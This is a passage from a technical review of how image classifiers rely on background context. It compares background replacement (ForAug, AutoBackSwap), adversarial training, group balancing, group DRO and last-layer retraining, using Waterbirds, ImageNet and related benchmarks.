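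The network relied much less on backgrounds, but it lost accuracy on the original images. It scored about 71% on random backgrounds, so the 3.8-point range puts its accuracy on original images at about 75% at most. The ResNet-50 trained on about four times as many images, all unedited, had a much larger background gap, which means it relied more on backgrounds. It was still more accurate on original images and also on random backgrounds, where it scored 75.6%, probably because it learned more about the objects from the additional photographs.

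Some of the lost accuracy may be due to poor composites, because the training set, unlike the test set, still contained the bad cut-outs.

### Replacement across the whole of ImageNet

ForAug applies the procedure to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k with better tools. Nauen and colleagues find the object with Grounded SAM, a pair of pretrained models that outline whatever a text prompt describes. For a photograph of a sorrel, the prompt is "a sorrel, a type of horse". They also prompt it with broader categories and produce up to three masks per image. For each mask, an inpainting model removes the object and fills the gap with plausible scenery.

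Six classifiers already trained on ImageNet then help to select the best mask, using this score:

score = ln(P_object) + ln(1 − P_background) + 2 ln(1 − |s − 0.1|)

P_object is the average probability the classifiers give the true class for the cut-out on grey. P_background is the same probability for the filled background, and s is the object's size divided by the background's size. The score favours a recognisable object, a background that shows little sign of the class and a fairly small mask. Nauen and colleagues also discard backgrounds in which the filled region covers at least 80% of the image, which removes about 10% of the backgrounds.

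In each pass over the data, the program pastes every object at a random position on a background that can come from any class. The pasted object's size depends on its original size and the size of the object originally in that background. The program sometimes uses the unedited photograph instead, with a probability that rises during training. It then applies ordinary augmentations, which can include Mixup and CutMix.

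If some photographs are left unedited, background replacement weakens the link between background and class but doesn't remove it. In the Waterbirds example, if half the images are unedited and half have random backgrounds, the background matches the class in 72.5% of images. The evidence it provides for the matching class then falls from log-odds of 2.94 to 0.97.

The table compares ImageNet accuracy, and the loss of accuracy on random backgrounds for centred 112-pixel objects, before and after Nauen and colleagues added ForAug.

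| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Loss on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.1% → 81.4% | 15.7 → 9.7 points |
| ViT-B | 77.6% → 81.1% | 18.4 → 10.0 points |
| ViT-L | 75.3% → 79.8% | 19.7 → 10.7 points |
| DeiT-S | 80.1% → 80.0% | 14.5 → 10.9 points |
| DeiT-B | 81.9% → 81.9% | 15.0 → 12.6 points |
| DeiT-L | 79.3% → 82.4% | 16.8 → 11.8 points |
| ResNet-101 | 79.4% → 80.4% | 17.4 → 15.0 points |

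The two smaller DeiTs became less dependent on the background even though their ImageNet accuracy didn't improve. With 56-pixel objects, however, the drop in accuracy on random backgrounds grew for five of the ten models tested, including ViT-L, where it rose from 18.0 to 20.1 points. Accuracy had still risen on both kinds of background, and each of the five kept a larger share of its accuracy when the background changed.

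These test images resemble ForAug's training images, since both show objects pasted onto inpainted scenery. Results on ordinary photographs are therefore better evidence of reliable inference. ForAug raised ViT-B's accuracy by 16 points on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that standard networks tend to misclassify. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between common and uncommon backgrounds on CounterAnimal. But ForAug changes the object's position and size as well as its background, so less reliance on context may not explain all of these gains.

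In another experiment, accuracy improved even when the background still predicted the label. ViT-S scored 79.1% on ImageNet without ForAug, 80.7% when each new background came from the object's own class and 81.4% when it could come from any class. Same-class backgrounds were thus enough for about two thirds of the gain. On TinyImageNet, a smaller set with 200 classes, accuracy similarly rose from 68.3% to 75.5% with same-class backgrounds and to 77.5% with backgrounds from any class. Much of the benefit seems to come from training on more varied images, so higher accuracy is weak evidence that a network relies less on the background.

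The unedited photographs were also essential. A ViT-S trained only on composites with filled backgrounds reached 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet, about ten points lower than without background replacement. Adding unedited photographs raised accuracy to 81.2%. When Nauen and colleagues pasted objects onto photographs that still contained their own objects, accuracy was 43.0%, probably because the label named only one of the two objects.

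Most of the extra computation happens before training. Preparing ImageNet with LaMa, the faster inpainting model, takes about 240 hours of GPU time, roughly twice as much as training one ViT-B. The alternative, Attentive Eraser, is about 14 times slower and produced only slightly better results on TinyImageNet. The masks and backgrounds take up 73 GB and can be reused. Pasting objects onto the backgrounds adds about 1% to training time.

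Generating each background from a text description takes more computation than reusing scenery from real images. Nauen and colleagues compared AGA, which generates backgrounds, with ForAug, which reuses them, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Preparing the images took 99.8 GPU-hours with AGA and 2.5 with ForAug. A ResNet-50 reached 89.8% accuracy with AGA and 91.7% with ForAug. Reusing real scenery also keeps the overall mix of backgrounds close to that of the original dataset.

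### When no training image breaks the link

Many methods for reducing reliance on context need at least a few training images that break the usual pattern, such as waterbirds on land. Background replacement can create such images. Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap does so without a large segmentation model, which might work poorly on industrial or scientific images.

For Waterbirds, one person spent a little over four hours marking which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contained the bird in 287 images, about 5% of the training set. A small network learned from these coarse masks to find the bird in the remaining images. An inpainting model filled in the backgrounds, and the program rotated, resized and moved each bird before pasting it onto a new background.

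The program picks one of the two classes at random, regardless of the bird's own class, and takes a background from that class. It needs no labels for which backgrounds show water. Since most waterbird photographs show water and most landbird photographs show land, every bird appears about equally often on water and on land.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a pretrained ResNet-50, with and without the unusual combinations in the training set.

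| Training method | All four groups | Only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Output layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier replacement method with full object masks | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Retraining the output layer works well with all four groups but fails when two are missing, because there are then no unusual images to balance. The earlier method by Chang and colleagues, which penalises a network for recognising the class after the object is removed, does much better but uses a detailed mask for every image. AutoBackSwap gave similar results, 90.8% and 89.8%, when a ViT replaced the ResNet-50.

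AutoBackSwap's advantage is smaller on other data. On Spawrious, it had the best worst-group accuracy of the trained methods on four of the six versions, by margins of 0.2 to 3.1 points. On the easiest version, it scored 88.9%, below standard training at 89.1%. CLIP, which was not trained on the task, beat AutoBackSwap on three versions. Roder and Schweighofer also created Spurious Vehicles, which contains 4,096 generated images of four vehicle types in four settings. Worst-group accuracy there was 9.5% with standard training, 87.2% with AutoBackSwap and 87.5% with Chang and colleagues' method. AutoBackSwap reached 90.1% when it used exact masks instead of the small network's predictions.

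The experiments only partly establish how little human labelling the method needs and how well it works without unusual images. Roder and Schweighofer measured the effort of human labelling only on Waterbirds. For Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles, they obtained the coarse masks from SAM 3, a large segmentation model. They also tuned all the methods using worst-group accuracy on validation images. On Waterbirds, they tuned with all four groups and kept the same settings after removing two groups from the training set, so unusual combinations of bird and background influenced the settings even when the network never trained on them.

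### Wrong masks, visible edges and context outside the background

Background replacement relies on the mask covering the whole object and nothing else. ForAug's masks are good but imperfect. On average, 91% of a mask's area lies inside the bounding boxes that people drew for ImageNet. When an image contains several objects of the same class, the mask can miss some of them and leave them in the background. The masks reach 98% of the boxes in images with one object but only 67% in images with four.

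Masks that are too small do more harm than masks that are too large. Nauen and colleagues found on TinyImageNet that accuracy fell quickly when they shrank the masks but stayed stable when they enlarged them. Roder and Schweighofer found the same with Waterbirds when they varied how much of a grid square the bird had to fill for the square to count as foreground. A small mask can cut off a distinctive part of the bird, such as the beak, and leave it in the background. The program may then paste a landbird over that background, so a piece of waterbird appears in an image labelled "landbird".

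AutoBackSwap reduces this problem by using two masks for each image. A strict mask cuts out the object with little of the old scenery, and a generous one removes the object from the background. The filled area doesn't have to look realistic, since filling it with the average colour of the remaining background lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points compared with the inpainting model.

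A mask that is too large keeps some of the original context with the object. Nauen and colleagues report that Grounded SAM often outlined a whole item when people had marked only part of it as the object. One example is the busby, a tall fur hat worn by soldiers. If the mask includes the soldier, every composite shows the uniform along with the hat, so the uniform predicts the label as well as before. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs wouldn't reveal this, because busbies usually appear on soldiers there too.

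ForAug's method of choosing masks has a related weakness. It favors backgrounds that the six classifiers don't associate with the class, but those classifiers were trained on ordinary ImageNet images. They may give "cow" a high probability because part of a cow remains or just because the background is a pasture. The effect is probably limited, since ForAug uses the score only to choose among the few masks available for each image.

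The second assumption is that the network won't depend on signs of pasting. Rough edges around every object don't favour any class, but they show the network where the object is. A network that had learned to use these edges would do worse on ordinary photographs, which lack them. This could partly explain the losses in accuracy after training only on composites, though poor masks and missing context could too. Softening the edges raised ForAug's ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points, but by then its training already included unedited photographs.

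Waterbirds can't test this assumption because its test images are also composites. Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles are better tests because an image generator produced each picture as a whole. AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5% on one version of Spawrious and by even more on Spurious Vehicles, so its benefits don't depend on the test images having pasted edges.

Background replacement treats everything inside the mask as the object and everything outside it as context. If a farmer stands beside a cow and the mask covers only the cow, the farmer stays in the background and can later appear behind a dog or a truck, which weakens the classifier's association between farmers and cows. But if the neighbouring object belongs to another class in the dataset, the composite image can show objects from two classes while being labelled with only one.

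A mask can't separate some context features from the object. The cut-out keeps the lighting, blur and colour tint of the original photograph, and any watermark that crosses the object. An animal cut out of one of Beery and colleagues' wildlife photographs would therefore still carry traces of the site where it was photographed. Roder and Schweighofer warn that their method doesn't correct misleading features of the object itself, such as texture, which style-transfer augmentation targets.

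For some classes, the surroundings are part of what the label means. For ImageNet's "lakeside" class, ForAug cuts out a piece of the scene as if it were an object. The maypoles in Piekarek and Szyc's tests present a similar problem. A network trained on maypoles with random backgrounds has to learn to label a bare pole "maypole", and it may then label other poles the same way.

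## Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training changes the whole image in ways that exploit the network's weaknesses, whereas background replacement changes only the part that a mask marks as context. Researchers designed adversarial training to protect networks from adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of changes too small for people to notice.

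### The training objective and why it seemed promising

Instead of the average loss on the original training images, adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each image within a small distance. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, write this as a min-max problem:

min over w of E[ max over x̂ with ‖x̂ − x‖_p ≤ ε of L(x̂, y; w) ]

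Here w is the network's weights, x an image, y its label, L the loss and E the average over the training data. The altered image x̂ can be at most a distance ε from x.

In each step of adversarial training, the program moves the image's pixel values in the direction that raises the loss and brings the total change back within the allowed limit. It repeats this a few times, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label.

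The norm p determines how the program measures the change. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each colour value, while an ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets every colour value change by about 0.016. An ℓ2 budget of 5 lets 25 values change from 0 to 1, or all 150,528 values in a 224×224-pixel colour image change by about 0.013 each.

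Researchers had good reason to expect adversarial training to favour object features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes the prevailing view at the time that networks are vulnerable because they rely on spurious correlations an attacker can manipulate. Training under attack should then push them toward features that are harder to manipulate, such as the object's shape.

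Some results support this view. Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks depend less on fine detail and do better on Stylized-ImageNet, where style transfer changes an object's texture but largely keeps its shape. Accuracy there rose from 7.4% to 13.2% for a ResNet-50 and from 9.1% to 16.8% for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, although both became less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

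But evidence that survives an attack can also come from the background. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 5 can disturb the fine texture of grass, but it can't turn a pasture into a beach. If replacing the grass with sand changed half the colour values by 0.3 each, the ℓ2 distance would be about 82. An altered photograph of a cow in a pasture therefore still shows the pasture, which still predicts the label "cow", as it does after random cropping or Mixup.

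In experiments on RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues found that ResNets trained against ℓ2 attacks had the lowest RFS of any group, well below that of standard ResNets. The adversarially trained ResNets were also among the models that lost the most accuracy when plain grey replaced the background.

### Why an attack can make context features useful

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi explain this with a linear regression model. The correct output depends only on the object features, plus a little noise. The context features are correlated with the object features but add no information about the output once the object features are known. With unlimited data, standard training gives the context features no weight.

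An attack adds a change δ to the input, which moves a linear model's prediction by the sum of each feature's change times its weight. If the p-norm of δ is at most ε, the largest possible movement is ε‖θ‖_q, where θ is the list of weights and the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker can always move the prediction further from the truth, so the strongest attack increases the size of every error by exactly ε‖θ‖_q.

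For data with a Gaussian distribution, the average squared error under attack is then

loss = (1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack. The model can lower this loss by predicting more accurately or by choosing weights with a smaller dual norm. For an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is also ℓ2. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the changes, it is the largest absolute weight.

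Suppose one object feature and one context feature are nearly always equal in the training data. Weights of (1, 0) use only the object, while (½, ½) use both and give almost the same predictions. The damage from an ℓ2 attack is proportional to the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is 1 for the first pair and √(¼ + ¼) = 0.71 for the second, so spreading the weight reduces the damage by 29%. For an ℓ∞ attack, the damage is proportional to the ℓ1 norm, which is 1 for both pairs, so spreading the weight does not reduce it.

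The difference comes from how each norm limits the attacker. An ℓ2 attacker has to divide a limited perturbation between the features, so changing a second feature means changing the first one less. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε at the same time.

Spreading weight across features can also be worthwhile under an ℓ∞ attack if the context feature is larger in scale. If it is three times larger, a weight of 1/6 contributes as much to the prediction as ½ did before, and the ℓ1 norm of the weights falls to ½ + 1/6 ≈ 0.67. The attacker can still change the feature by only ε, which is now a smaller fraction of its size.

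Spreading has a drawback because the context feature sometimes disagrees with the object. The table applies the formula to two features with a correlation of 0.95. The object feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the output noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Attack | Scale of the context feature | Budget ε | Loss using the object only | Loss using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.061 |
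| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.266 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.434 |
| ℓ∞ | 3 | 0.5 | 0.340 | 0.246 |

With the small ℓ2 budget, relying equally on both features loses more accuracy than it preserves. A little context still helps, since weights of (0.9, 0.1) give a loss of 0.034. The best share of context grows with the budget.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found the same pattern in simulations with two object features and three context features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, a larger budget moved more weight to the context features. Under ℓ∞ attacks, this happened only when they enlarged the context features. They then broke the correlation between object and context in the test data. Models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable to this shift than models restricted to object features.

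The same arithmetic suggests why a background might be especially useful against ℓ2 attacks. If a linear model averages a cue over n pixels, each pixel gets a weight of 1/n. The ℓ2 norm of these weights is 1/√n, while the sum of their absolute values is 1 for any n. A large area therefore protects a cue from an ℓ2 attack but not from an ℓ∞ attack, where only higher contrast helps. A large object has the same advantage, but the background often covers more of the image.

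The theory assumes that object and context features are separate inputs, which is reasonable for a background but not for a colour tint over the whole image. It also assumes unlimited data. Most importantly, it can't describe a case where adversarial training reduces reliance on context, because standard training in this model doesn't use context at all.

### Tests on twenty ResNets

To test the prediction on real networks, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi compared 20 publicly available networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with a standard ResNet-18 and a standard ResNet-50. Ten of the adversarially trained networks were ResNet-18s and ten were ResNet-50s. Each group of ten had one network for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

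Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 scored 75.8% on ImageNet, while the adversarially trained models scored 74.1% with the smallest ℓ2 budget, 56.1% with the largest, and 54.5% with the largest ℓ∞ budget. This complicates the comparison because lower accuracy can shrink the background gap even if reliance on backgrounds stays the same.

Despite this, the background gap on ImageNet-9 was larger than the standard network's in nine of the ten ℓ2 models, but in only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. Dividing the gap by accuracy on Mixed-Same partly corrects for differences in overall accuracy. By this measure, the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its Mixed-Same accuracy when tested on random backgrounds, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

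On Waterbirds, the researchers froze each encoder and trained only a new output layer, so that the features would stay robust to attacks. They compared accuracy on birds against their usual background with accuracy on birds against the other background. The difference was larger than the standard network's in all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models. On both datasets, the difference tended to grow with the perturbation budget.

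The noise tests also showed a difference between the norms. On RIVAL10, RFS fell under both kinds of adversarial training, and under ℓ2 training it fell further as the budget grew. The earlier RIVAL10 study found that the budget made little difference, and it isn't clear why the results differ. A similar score on Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the important regions of ImageNet photographs, fell under ℓ2 training but not under ℓ∞ training.

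Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest that the number of classes explains the different ℓ∞ results. RIVAL10 has ten classes with quite distinct backgrounds, whereas Salient ImageNet-1M uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With so many classes, a small change to a background may be enough to make it suit a different class. Background features would then have a smaller scale, and the theory predicts that ℓ∞ training favours them only when their scale is large. The researchers didn't measure this scale, so their explanation is still a conjecture.

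They repeated the tests on Wide ResNet-50, a version with wider layers, and on five other convolutional designs, with similar results. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 5 made the Wide ResNet-50's background gap 50% larger than it was with standard training. Some ℓ∞ models had smaller gaps than the standard network, which the theory doesn't explain.

#### Photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds

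Two other datasets help distinguish a general loss of accuracy from a problem with context. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other corruptions to whole photographs, so a cow photographed in a pasture still appears in one. ObjectNet contains photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

Across the 20 models, accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, the fraction was lower for the adversarially trained models than for the others. Their lower overall accuracy can't explain that difference, and the ImageNet-C result makes it less likely that they are generally worse at classifying altered images.

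Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi attribute the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet to greater reliance on spurious features. However, ObjectNet varies the angle of objects as well as their backgrounds. Adversarial training might have made the networks worse at recognising objects from unusual angles, such as a chair lying on its side. The ObjectNet result therefore supports the background tests but can't establish the cause alone.

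*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that resistance to adversarial attacks doesn't imply resistance to natural distribution shifts. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which tests whether predictions stay correct across similar video frames, standard networks were still more accurate under the shift than adversarially trained ones.

#### More evidence from the background, or less from the object?

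A larger background gap after adversarial training could mean either that the network now gives more weight to the background or that it now has weaker evidence from the object.

The large drop in ordinary accuracy suggests that weaker object evidence is part of the explanation. A network may have to stop using details such as a bird's feather pattern because an attacker can easily alter them. The linear theory predicts that weight moves from object to context, but we can't tell the two explanations apart from accuracy alone, as the Waterbirds calculation showed.

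Another experiment shows more directly that context can help a network resist attacks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi used standard training to train ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tinted most images from five classes red and most from the other five green, and kept the same link between tint and class in the test images. The stronger the link, the more accurate the networks were under attack. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as accuracy on unattacked images.

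The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, while the largest ℓ∞ budget in the ImageNet models, 8/255, is about 0.03. An attack of that size couldn't remove the tint, so a network that used it relied on a feature the attacker could barely change. The researchers acknowledge that this example is contrived.

They found a similar effect with real backgrounds. They fine-tuned networks either on Mixed-Same, where the background suits the class, or on Mixed-Rand, where it doesn't, and tested each network on the kind of image it was fine-tuned on. The networks with informative backgrounds were more accurate, and in nearly all cases their advantage was larger under attack. So if a developer measures a network's robustness only on data like its training data, the network could score better because it relies more on the background.

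### When ℓ∞ attacks can reduce reliance on context

In the ℓ∞ results, half the models had larger background gaps and the rest had smaller or equal gaps. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang identified conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations should make a classifier rely less on context.

Their model has two classes and two features. The object feature always follows the class, while the context feature agrees with the class in a fraction ζ of the training examples. Both features are noisy, so even the object feature doesn't always identify the class. The best classifier on the training data therefore relies partly on context, and adversarial training could reduce that reliance. The earlier theory had no such reliance to reduce.

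Feature separability measures how easily a feature's two values can be told apart despite the noise. Its definition is

m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

where μ and −μ are the centres of the feature's two clusters and Σ describes the spread around them. For a single number with a standard deviation of 1, this is just μ². If the centres are at 1 and −1, m is 1, and a threshold at zero identifies the correct cluster 84% of the time. With centres at 2 and −2, m is 4 and the threshold is right 98% of the time.

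Adversarial training is hard to analyse exactly because the attack changes whenever the network changes. Wang, Pan and Wang simplify it to four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the original data.
2. Shift every training example in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. Train a second classifier on the shifted data.
4. Test both classifiers on unshifted data in which the context feature agrees with the class only half the time.

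They found that ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy on the balanced test data over a broad range of separabilities when the correlation between context and class was moderate. These perturbations could also raise accuracy when the correlation was strong and the object feature was more separable than the context feature. When the correlation was strong but the context feature was more separable, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could lower accuracy.

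The strength of the correlation matters because an ℓ∞ attack moves each feature by the same amount against the true class, so the feature with the smaller average signal loses a larger share of that signal. For a rough calculation, suppose the object clusters are at 1 and −1, the context clusters are at 2 and −2, and the attack moves each feature by 0.2.

| Feature | Average signal for the true class | Signal after the attack | Share lost |
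|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Context, agrees with the class 60% of the time | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Context, agrees with the class 95% of the time | 1.8 | 1.6 | 11% |

With 60% agreement, the context feature loses more of its signal than the object feature, so the second classifier benefits from using context less. With 95% agreement, the object feature loses more. If the object clusters were instead at 3 and −3, the object feature would lose only 7% of its signal, and the classifier would again benefit more from relying on it.

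An ℓ2 attack instead changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. This does the most damage to the feature that classifier relies on most, so the second classifier tends to spread its weight across more features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi gave a similar explanation for ℓ2 attacks.

Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions on artificial data with one number for each feature. They got similar results when they recalculated the attack at every training step, so their shortcut seems to be a fair substitute for adversarial training in this setting. But all the classifiers were linear, and the main analysis used a budget of 0.01, which moves a cluster by at most 2% of its distance from zero. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about the effects of large budgets.

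They didn't test any photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure or adjust how separable an object or background is in real images. Their analysis could explain the smaller background gaps in some ℓ∞ models, but so could lower overall accuracy.

### Adversarially trained vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. The transformers in the RIVAL10 study were not adversarially trained, and there appears to be no published test, even from 2025 or 2026, of how adversarial training changes a vision transformer's background gap, RFS or accuracy on Waterbirds. The linear theory doesn't depend on the network's design, but attention could change which features an attacker can easily disturb.

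The closest evidence comes from ObjectNet. The table shows results Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 for networks with standard or adversarial training, the latter at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last column is ObjectNet accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 66.1% | 17.9% → 9.1% | 0.24 → 0.14 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 17.7% | 0.32 → 0.23 |
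| ViT-S | 74.4% → 70.2% | 13.1% → 11.5% | 0.18 → 0.16 |

The ratio fell for the transformer too, but much less than for the two convolutional networks. Adversarial training may do less harm to transformers, but this result isn't enough to show that their design protects against greater reliance on context. It comes from one small transformer, ViT-S, which started with the lowest ObjectNet accuracy, and ObjectNet changes viewpoints as well as backgrounds.

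*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuned transformers were more confident in correct answers and reached them in earlier layers. The training images contained common corruptions, which affect both the object and the background, so the experiment doesn't show which one the transformers relied on.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, included large adversarially trained transformers but didn't measure reliance on backgrounds. They tested ViT-B/16, Swin-L, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L on images generated to make them disagree. For each image, a search algorithm adjusted the image generator's input until one network favoured, for example, "lion" and another favoured "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgments for each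 of the 1,008 images.

Each of the four networks agreed with people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made so that it and another network would disagree. Because the two networks always chose opposite labels, their agreement with any person had to average 50%. The result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgment than the others.

A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better didn't agree with people significantly more often.

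Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls predictions only within a small distance of the training images. Beyond that distance, the objective does not directly constrain the boundaries between classes. A photograph of a cow on a beach is much farther than that from any photograph of a cow in a pasture, so a network can meet the training objective perfectly and still misclassify the beach photograph.

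## Balancing the training data and retraining the output layer

A training set may already contain a few photographs like the cow on the beach. In Waterbirds, the 56 training images of waterbirds on land contribute just over 1% of the average loss, so they have little influence on standard training. Group balancing and group distributionally robust optimisation increase that influence. Deep feature reweighting and SpuFix keep the trained encoder and change only how its features determine the class scores.

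### Group balancing

Group balancing makes every combination of class and context equally common during training. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Subsampling keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and a random 56 images from each other group, which leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the set. Resampling keeps every image but draws equally often from each group, so each waterbird on land appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.

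Either way, half the birds of each class now have a water background, and the log-odds evidence from the background falls from 2.94 to zero. Replacing backgrounds across classes has the same effect and also puts each bird in new surroundings, whereas resampling only repeats the same 56 photographs, which a large network can memorise.

Sagawa and colleagues compared resampling with standard training on Waterbirds, choosing the best settings for each. Resampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 95.1%.

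### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

min over w of max over g of E_g[L(x, y; w)]

Here w is the network's weights, g is a group, and E_g is the average over that group's training images. Unlike adversarial training, group DRO searches for the worst group and leaves the images unchanged.

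In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and adjusts these weights during training:

1. Start with equal weights for all groups.
2. Draw a training image and compute its loss.
3. Multiply its group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network, scaling the step by the group's weight, and return to step 2.

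Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. After one image from each group, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60. The harder group keeps gaining weight until its loss falls. Training takes less than 5% longer than the standard method.

Resampling gives each group a fixed weight, although some groups are harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimises an average loss with some fixed set of weights. Neural network losses aren't convex, and for non-convex losses they construct an example with two data points where group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. The practical difference on Waterbirds was small. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, against 88.0% for resampling, but its average accuracy was 93.5%, lower than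 resampling's.

#### Why group DRO needs regularisation

A large network can fit every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so giving some groups more weight has almost no effect, and the errors appear only on new images. Regularisation prevents this by limiting how closely the network can fit its training data. The table shows Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds test images.

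| Regularisation | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight penalty, 300 passes over the data | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary weight penalty, one pass | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularisation helps group DRO and harms standard training because neither network could fit all the images under the strong penalty. Standard training minimised the average loss at the expense of the rare groups. Its accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

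The model still generalises worse on small groups than on large ones. With group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training focuses more on the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

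#### Group labels

Group DRO needs a context label as well as a class label for every training image, but not for the images it later classifies. The context labels can be imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. They replaced the gender label with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with standard training.

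The Waterbirds results also depend on the validation set Sagawa and colleagues used to choose the settings, in which each class is split equally between land and water. A set of the same size with the training set's proportions would have only about 14 waterbirds on land, so one bird would change that group's accuracy by seven points. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on such a set would probably be harder and noisier.

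### Deep feature reweighting

Group DRO trains the whole network with group labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that it can be enough to refit the output layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the network normally on all the training images.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the output layer.
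3. Run the encoder on a smaller set of images in which the context doesn't predict the class.
4. Fit a new output layer to the resulting features.

A small example shows how refitting the output layer can correct an error. Suppose the encoder produces two numbers, an object signal and a background signal, each positive when it supports the true class and negative when it supports the other class. The original output layer weights them by 1 and 1.2, and the refitted layer weights them by 1 and 0.1. The answer is correct when the score, which is the weighted sum of the two signals, is positive.

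| Background | Object signal | Background signal | Original score | Refitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the class | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Conflicts with the class | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

The refitted layer classifies the second image correctly from the same features. It gives the background little weight because the background conflicts with the class in half of the refitting images. If the scores are log-odds, the average cross-entropy on those images is 0.45 with the original weights and 0.31 with the new ones.

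A real ResNet-50 encoder produces 2,048 features, which may not separate neatly into bird and background. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that a trained network's class score for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Adding the two signals is therefore a reasonable approximation on this dataset.

#### Results on Waterbirds

Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% for group DRO. It needed context labels only for the roughly 1,200 validation images. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because most birds in that average have a matching background and the new output layer relies less on the background.

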